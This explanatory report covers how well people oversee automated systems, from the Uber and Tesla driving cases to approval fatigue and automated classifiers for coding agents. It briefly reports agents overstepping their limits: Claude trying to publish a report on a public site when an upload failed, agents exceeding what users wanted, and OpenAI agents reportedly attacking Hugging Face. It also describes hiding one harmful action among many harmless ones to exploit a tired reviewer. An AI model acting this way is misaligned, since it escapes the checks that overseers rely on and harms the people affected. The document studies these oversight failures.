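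| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Detected an emergency and held back the brakes for one second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looked at the road |
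| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's lane.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input at that time. Other records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator got no alert until it was too late, so she would have had to spot the woman herself.

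Uber had removed or weakened several other safeguards. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

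Uber's software could also brake firmly, but its engineers feared false alarms, so they made it wait one second after detecting an emergency. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If firm braking could no longer prevent the collision by then, the software only slowed the car gradually, even though firm braking would have made the impact less severe.

Until the autumn of 2017, two employees rode in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The new tablet made it easier to record events, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it. Supervisors could have checked her attention on video but rarely watched the recordings.

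### A personal lapse and a predictable one

Uber banned phones at the wheel, and the operator, who had completed at least three weeks of training, knew the rule but broke it. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds continuously. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the software.

It also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had driven this route 73 times with the software in control, so she may well have come to expect that nothing would happen. But she placed the phone in the console before the drive began, so her attention did not simply drift during a long watch.

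Uber could have expected that some operator would watch a video on shift, even though it could not have known which one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, although it checked footage of operators infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. The company employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. If one in 100 watched a video on any given shift, two or three would do so each time all 254 worked a shift.

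Canellas and Haga describe a legal test under which a designer may be liable for an accident if scientists already knew of a systematic relationship between such accidents and a precaution the designer failed to take. Under this test, the operator's fault in choosing to look at her phone doesn't cancel Uber's fault in choosing to make the pedestrian's safety depend on her attention.

After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to her supervisor. These changes were meant to keep the operator attentive. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, which works whether or not anyone is watching.

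### What driver monitoring measures

Ordinary cars with Level 2 systems also monitor their drivers. The older method uses a torque sensor to measure the twisting force on the steering wheel. A driver who holds the wheel perfectly still can set off a warning, while one who reads a message and nudges the wheel from time to time does not.

A camera pointed at the driver's face estimates which way her head or eyes are turned. It can detect a glance at a phone, which a torque sensor misses, but not whether she has understood what is in front of her.

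In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had drivers supervise a very reliable system on a test track until it failed to react to an obstacle, either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the obstacle. They apparently expected the car to deal with it, and neither a camera nor a torque sensor can measure that expectation.

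When a monitoring system detects inattention, it usually starts with a symbol or a sound and then escalates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has set time limits for this escalation. According to its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), a car should use two kinds of alert, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds of the driver's disengagement. Within 20 seconds, it should add a third kind or start to slow down. If the driver still does not respond, the car should be slowing down by 35 seconds, and it should call for help and lock her out of the automation for the rest of the drive.

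These limits are too long to help in a crash like the one in Tempe. The operator's last downward glance lasted about five seconds, so a system that waited ten seconds would not have warned her before the impact. It would have detected her 26.5-second glance on the previous lap, and that warning might have changed her behaviour. A shorter limit would catch more dangerous glances, but it would also produce more warnings for drivers who are only checking a mirror or the speedometer.

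In March 2024 IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. None passed every driver-monitoring test. BMW's system, for instance, did not react when testers covered the camera or the driver's face. In January 2026 IIHS still listed no system as good, although its list covered no model year later than 2024.

The overall ratings also depend on features that have little to do with attention. Ford's BlueCruise did well on attention reminders and was acceptable on driver monitoring, but was rated poor overall, partly because of its rules on seat belts and emergency braking. The ratings show which safeguards a car has, but IIHS would need crash data to show how many accidents those safeguards prevent.

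### The Tesla recall

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those 59. Investigators also examined drivers' responses in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of these, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

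The Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* appears to quote an earlier review of crashes at emergency scenes. In 11 crashes with detailed data, the drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for engagement and the car had detected their hands on the wheel, yet none had taken evasive action between two and five seconds before the impact.

NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak monitoring with unusually permissive automation. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering by hand, and switched off when they did so. Competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed assisting. Drivers of cars that allow some manual steering are more inclined to take an active role, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*.

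NHTSA's review of crashes cannot show how often attentive drivers prevented one, or how dangerous Autopilot is per mile. Tesla's crash data also have gaps, because its cars mostly report only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. But the review does show that drivers could meet Autopilot's engagement criteria and still miss an obstacle for many seconds.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's controls through a software update. According to a passage quoted by Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to the automatic steering.

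Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. When the regulator tested cars with the driver camera covered, it could not identify a difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes alone don't show that the update failed, because the regulator gave no mileage for the updated cars and no matching crash rate for older software.

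By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars (98.8 per cent) had received the software remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent result for a recall, but the figure doesn't measure where the drivers of those cars are looking.

### How drivers adapt to reminders

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove Teslas for a month. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports that the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. For roughly half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but had not turned the wheel enough for the torque sensor to detect.

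Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. Around the time of the warnings, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned how quickly to nudge the wheel and how soon they could let go again. A manufacturer that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

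The lockout had limited effect on one driver, who accounted for 12 of the study's 16 lockouts. Each lockout lasted only for the rest of the trip, and a longer suspension might have worked better.

A second study followed 29 people as they drove a Volvo for a month. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often when the automation was on. Two of the three groups did these things more often in the second half of the month. The third group, which drove with improved reminders, was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. The groups also differed in other ways, so the researchers could not tell whether the software changes had affected behaviour.

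Both studies were small and used older cars, and neither compared the same system with and without reminders, so a car with no reminders might have produced even more distraction. Still, drivers will tend to learn whatever satisfies the sensor, and turning a wheel slightly is much easier than watching a road for an hour.

### Inserted test targets

Airports test whether baggage screeners can find a weapon by using software to add the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener has to report it, and the machine then shows that it was a test. This practice, called threat image projection, makes targets more frequent and gives screeners feedback that they would rarely get from real weapons.

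In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried to stop people from missing rare targets. Several of their attempts failed, but a series of short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, participants kept a better threshold for reporting targets even when targets became rare again and feedback stopped.

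Adding false items also leads to more false alarms, because people report errors more readily without necessarily getting better at spotting them. For example, the invoice clerk checks 1,000 payments, ten of them wrong, and considers a needless query as bad as a missed error. Under the threshold rule used earlier, she misses 54 per cent of the errors. If the firm adds 30 false invoices, 40 of the 1,030 items are wrong, and she misses 36 per cent. She finds about two more of the ten real errors, but her needless queries rise from about one to about five.

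The test invoices take an hour and a half of her time, at three minutes each, and someone has to make sure the bank never pays them. The test invoices also have to resemble real mistakes. If every one comes from a supplier she has never heard of, she will learn to look for unfamiliar names and may still overlook a changed account number.

### Rest and rotation

Breaks can counter the decline in detection during a long watch. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, the source of Bainbridge's half-hour limit, people missed about 16 per cent of signals in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second. When they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests, this decline did not appear. Similarly, under EU rules, airport screeners should normally spend no more than 20 minutes at a time reviewing images of cabin baggage.

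If monitors take half-hour rests, a post that must be watched continuously needs two people. The firm can lower the cost of the second person by giving both other work between watches, although other work may restore attention less well than real rest. Breaks do little to reduce complacency, which affects rested people too.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to show a person the system's recommendation only after she has made her own decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. They followed wrong advice less often with the designs that made them think first than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited more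 than others.

Deciding first may also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists an AI tool for reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

The method therefore suits decisions in which accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice. A firm that applies it to all 479 of the agent's weekly payments still does much of the work the agent was meant to save. The firm could instead require a first judgement only for large payments or a random sample.

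### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation should help a person check an answer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, including the incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

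Sources help because a reader can compare them with the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) makes a similar point, based on experiments in which people solved mazes with AI advice. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice substantially easier than solving the maze alone. The clerk can check an invoice more easily if the screen shows the order next to it instead of a label saying they match. Showing the order uses more screen space and takes longer to read. The display must also take the order from the original record, because a copy produced by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake.

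Confidence displays have a different weakness. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson asked 400 people to solve logic problems or estimate quantities in pictures. The participants answered alone, received advice from a language model and then answered again. Some versions of the advice carried a disclaimer or highlighted uncertain passages. These additions reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the model's advice.

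A general warning can therefore reduce the benefit the firm gets from correct advice. Even an accurate confidence display helps only with errors that the system rates as uncertain. If the agent gives the $48,000 invoice a confidence rating of 99 per cent, the display gives the clerk another reason to release it.

### Detection over months of use

Rest during long watches and practice with frequent targets and feedback have the best evidence of restoring detection. Having people make their own judgement before they see the system's advice, and giving them explanations they can easily check, can stop them from following bad advice, provided that they are able to judge the case at all. Steering-wheel sensors and reminders that can be silenced with a nudge mostly make drivers appear attentive. Gaze cameras work better because they make drivers look at the road, but the drivers who crashed on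 the test track were also looking at the road.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments that lasted a single session. The Tesla study ran for a month, and drivers adapted to the safeguard within that time. Office workers may adapt too. A clerk who must record her own judgement before seeing the agent's could start typing "approve" for every invoice, much as the drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

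Airports have inserted test images for years, but when scores on those images rise, screeners may have become better at finding weapons or only at recognising the test images. A firm can tell which has happened with its clerk by keeping a second set of test invoices that contain other kinds of error and never giving her feedback on them. If she catches more of the familiar tests each month but no more of the others, she is learning the tests, and the firm should not expect her to catch more of the agent's real mistakes.

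## How many AI agents and actions can one person review?

Even if a clerk stays attentive all day, she can't spend the same time on two agents' work, so the number of agents she can oversee depends on how often each one needs her attention and how long she takes each time.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers faced this problem when they wanted one operator to run several robots. In 2003 Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise:

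fan-out = (time a robot runs unattended + time each intervention takes) ÷ time each intervention takes.

The same formula works for software. If a coding agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs a programmer for four, it takes up four of every 24 minutes, so she can keep six agents going. But after dealing with five other agents, she may not remember what this one was doing. If she needs another four minutes to find out, each intervention takes eight minutes and fan-out falls to 28 ÷ 8, or 3.5. She could get back to six if each agent ran unattended for 40 minutes instead of 20, or if a clear summary of its work saved her the extra four minutes.

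Waymo's ratio of one remote assistant to 43 cars fits the formula only if cars drive, on average, at least 42 times as long between interventions as an intervention lasts.

The unattended time ends when the work stops being good enough, which may be well before the agent asks for help. An agent that reports back every hour but usually goes wrong after 20 minutes needs someone to check it after 20 minutes.

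Cummings and Mitchell, who studied how many drones one operator can control, added waiting time to the basic formula, which assumes that agents need attention one at a time. A drone may wait while the operator works out its situation, while she deals with other drones, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. If the times vary at random around averages of 20 and four minutes, a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times shows that each of the six agents waits an average of almost six minutes each time it needs the programmer, even though she is idle for about a fifth of the day. Together, the six finish about as much work as 4.8 agents that never wait. These waits only delay the coding agents' work, but a drone may run out of fuel while it waits.

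In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. Supervising them all would take 5,000 people at a fan-out of six agents per person, or about 8,600 at a fan-out of 3.5. Unless thousands of people were watching, most of those agents must have worked alone for far longer than 20 minutes or been supervised by other software.

### Fifteen seconds per request

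Many coding agents ask for permission much more often than every 20 minutes, because they stop before each command that could change something. If a programmer runs eight agents and each makes 30 requests an hour, she gets 240 requests an hour and has 15 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. That is long enough to recognise a familiar command, but not to find out whether the folder an agent wants to delete contains the only copy of a customer's data.

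If each of an hour's 240 requests needed a one-minute check, they would take her four hours. If only one in ten needed a minute and she could deal with each of the others in five seconds, the whole set would take 42 minutes. She can keep up only if she can tell almost at once which 24 requests need the full minute.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A newer Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97 per cent.

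A high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, just as the low override rate at the bank didn't. If five in 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5 per cent and someone who never reads them approves 100 per cent.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the command. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

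This result supports Brandwine's prediction that people who approve one action after another soon do it badly, and it includes measurements, which his example of the nurse does not. But the testers were not risking their own code, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic was testing a product that replaces manual approval, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

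Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject one. For example, a programmer may turn down a safe plan because she prefers another design.

Many commands run without a person reviewing them. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

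People also change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. According to data that Anthropic published in February 2026, summarised by the news site The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupt rises from about 5 to 9 per cent. Experienced users seem to stop approving each action and instead step in when they see something they don't like.

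However, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report on these data, cautions that manual approval was the default setting. Some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start but taken a while to change the setting. An interruption also doesn't show that a user caught a mistake, since she may just be adding a detail she forgot, and a user who isn't looking at the screen can't interrupt at all.

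### When output doubles

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the main version.

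The company reached the target in ten months. Active developers produced an average of 44.3 pull requests each in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. AI may not account for all of the increase, because everyone's output was rising at the time. In their most cautious estimate, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to a developer's own use of AI.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

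| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had time to discuss about three a month and to have approved the rest without reading them carefully, although a reviewer can also read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

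The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65. People reviewed more than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

Yet the usual measures of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence because a company could merge every pull request without checking any of them. Reverts are more informative because they happen after a change has been merged. If the AI had suddenly started to write broken code, developers would probably have undone more of it.

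Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, so reverts don't reveal a security hole that nobody has found or a program that will be hard to modify in two years. Developers may also repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. He et al. checked for this and found no sign that AI-written changes led to extra repairs within two weeks, though they could not link a repair to the particular file it fixed. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage.

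Other firms may see smaller increases, because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new programs, where AI helped most. But reviewers elsewhere were also under pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and finds that human reviewers write fewer comments per thousand lines of code than they used to. Pull requests traceable to AI were less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive accounts caused most of it.

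### A model of a tiring reviewer

Asking people to review more actions could make a system less safe if the extra work makes them review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this possibility with a simulation.

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Most were chosen because they are hard to judge, such as installing a software package or running a disguised command to delete files. An automated guard then used fixed rules and a language model to give each action a risk score. Actions that score above a threshold go to a reviewer, and the others run without review.

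Turan also measured how far three language models agreed on the labels when told to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-bound reviewer. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the instructions gave the models different attitudes to risk, some of the disagreement was built in, and the figure can't show how often human reviewers would agree.

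The reviewer is also simulated. Turan assumes that she judges perfectly until she reaches her capacity, then becomes two percentage points less accurate with each further action, until she catches only one in five dangerous actions. If her capacity is 25 actions, the safest policy sends her 64 per cent of all actions, and 42 per cent of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 57 per cent if she reviews everything. If her capacity is 50, the safest policy sends her 72 per cent, and 22 per cent of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 39 per cent if she reviews everything.

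The simulation uses data for the labels and risk scores but assumes the reviewer's fatigue, and Turan acknowledges that the rise and fall in safety results from this assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, whereas Mackworth's participants maintained their detection rate when they rested every half-hour.

A simpler formula shows how much depends on the assumed fatigue. Let *e* be the share of actions that the system escalates, and suppose it picks them at random. A fresh reviewer catches 90 per cent of the dangerous actions she sees, and she loses up to 80 per cent of that ability as her load grows:

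share of dangerous actions caught = 0.9*e*(1 − 0.8*e*).

If the system escalates everything, she catches 18 per cent. The best it can do is escalate 62.5 per cent of the actions, in which case she catches about 28 per cent. Escalating only a quarter of them also catches 18 per cent, with a quarter of the work. But if a full load reduces her ability to detect danger by only 40 per cent, the 0.8 becomes 0.4, and the best policy is to escalate everything, which catches 54 per cent. In this formula, extra escalation does harm only if a full load would reduce her ability by more than half.

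The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers is a relative drop of about 70 per cent, which would pass that mark if fatigue caused all of it. Nobody can be sure it did without an experiment that randomly assigns how many prompts each person sees before the dangerous one.

Fatigue could also help an attacker hide one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeds 40 per cent of the time if the system escalates 88 per cent of them to the reviewer. If the system escalates only 26 per cent, the reviewer is still fresh and the attack fails. With enough harmless actions, the attack succeeds against either policy.

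### Directing attention by risk

Ranking actions well by risk helps far more than finding the ideal share of actions to escalate. If the top fifth of the ranking contains 80 per cent of the dangerous actions, the reviewer in the simple formula catches about 60 per cent of all dangerous actions by looking at that fifth. She would catch 15 per cent by looking at a fifth chosen at random.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes human approval of every action as already under strain and cites Microsoft's similar view that people should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. But reviewers would then never see the dangerous actions that the system ranks as safe, which make up a fifth of the dangerous actions in the example.

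The best test of ranking by risk comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were about 7 per cent of the total.

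Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the group screened with AI support needed 61,248 readings, 44.2 per cent fewer than the 109,692 in the group without it. Radiologists still found more cancers with AI support (338 against 262), with almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

Finding more cancers in screening doesn't prove that fewer went undetected, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a screening that did not detect them and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the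 results showed that AI-supported screening was not more than 20 per cent worse, the margin the researchers had set in advance. Screening with AI support also detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 per cent compared with 73.8 per cent without it.

So hospitals can cut human reading almost in half without missing more cancers, at least in a programme like Sweden's. But the AI also marked suspicious spots on images with scores of 8 or more, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from directing the radiologists' attention and how much from the marks. The radiologists first read each image without the marks, much like the people in the previous experiments who had to judge before they saw the advice. They could see the risk score from the start, though, which the researchers intended to make them more suspicious of high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms over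 the others.

The radiologists used their own judgement as well as the AI's ratings. The AI rated 1.2 per cent of examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists were told to call those women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9 per cent.

The trial also differs from agent oversight because a radiologist still read every image, whereas an agent's action usually runs without any human check unless the system escalates it. Removing the second reader is much safer than removing the only one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past screening images, shows why. The AI version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45 per cent of interval cancers. Some interval cancers may not have been visible yet, so the AI didn't necessarily miss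 the other 55 per cent. Still, the score is less useful for cancers that radiologists miss than for those they already find. A newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening, but did no better on interval cancers.

### Fewer things to approve

A firm can also reduce the number of requests by limiting what an agent can damage. For example, it can confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer where the agent can run commands without reaching anything else. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers can restore earlier versions. Neither method requires anyone's attention while the agent works.

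But a useful agent eventually has to affect something outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that each new ability needs extra configuration and that network access breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't make the agent's work correct, and a mistake such as deleting a customer record can do harm before anyone finds and reverses it.

Approving plans instead of individual actions also saves attention. If each of the eight agents presents one plan an hour, the programmer has seven and a half minutes to review each plan, instead of 15 seconds for each request. She can also judge whether the whole task makes sense, which is hard to tell from a single command.

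But she can't approve in advance what the agent will do if the plan fails. In one case at Anthropic, Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it. A plan that said "upload the report" would have looked harmless. Plan approval therefore works best if the agent has to ask again before doing anything the plan didn't include, and if something other than the agent decides when it has to ask.

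### Automated reviewers

The check that stopped the upload is part of auto mode, which Anthropic made the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. A second AI system, called a classifier, judges each risky action in place of the user. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When it blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

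In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught six that it had let through. Its performance did not fall as sessions grew longer.

But those commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

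The classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, the programmer's 240 requests an hour would produce about one needless block an hour, which the agent would often get round without help. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, reports that about 7 per cent of chats with its automated reviewer interrupt the user at least once. With so few interruptions, a person has time to review the cases that remain.

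Whether the person is better off with the classifier depends on how carefully she would have checked without it. Anthropic calls the 17 per cent a big improvement for someone who has switched off all checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every command. It still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and users chose the mode themselves, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

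An automated reviewer may share the agent's blind spots if both use similar models, as with the two invoice agents that misread the same layouts. It can also create work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 89 per cent said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. The survey suggests that teams adopt such tools because they are overloaded, so comparing teams with and without them can make the tools look less helpful than they are. It does not support the idea that automated review removes the problem of too many changes.

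### Checking a sample afterwards

A firm can let actions go ahead and have someone study a few of them later. The reviewer can take as much time as she needs for each one, with no agent waiting for her. If the firm draws the sample at random, it can also estimate how many errors get past all the other checks. This is the only remedy that reveals what a risk ranking misses, provided the sample includes actions the system rated as safe.

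Small samples often miss rare errors. If one action in 100 is wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a frequent fault, such as an agent that regularly picks the wrong cost code, but it is likely to miss a single payment to a fraudster.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the AI's work. At the company that doubled its output, a developer who spent an afternoon reviewing colleagues' changes had less time for the pull requests that counted towards her own target. A separate auditor wouldn't have that conflict, but the firm would have to pay someone whose work slows the others down.

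Even good auditors review actions only after they happen, sometimes long after. From 11 to 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.
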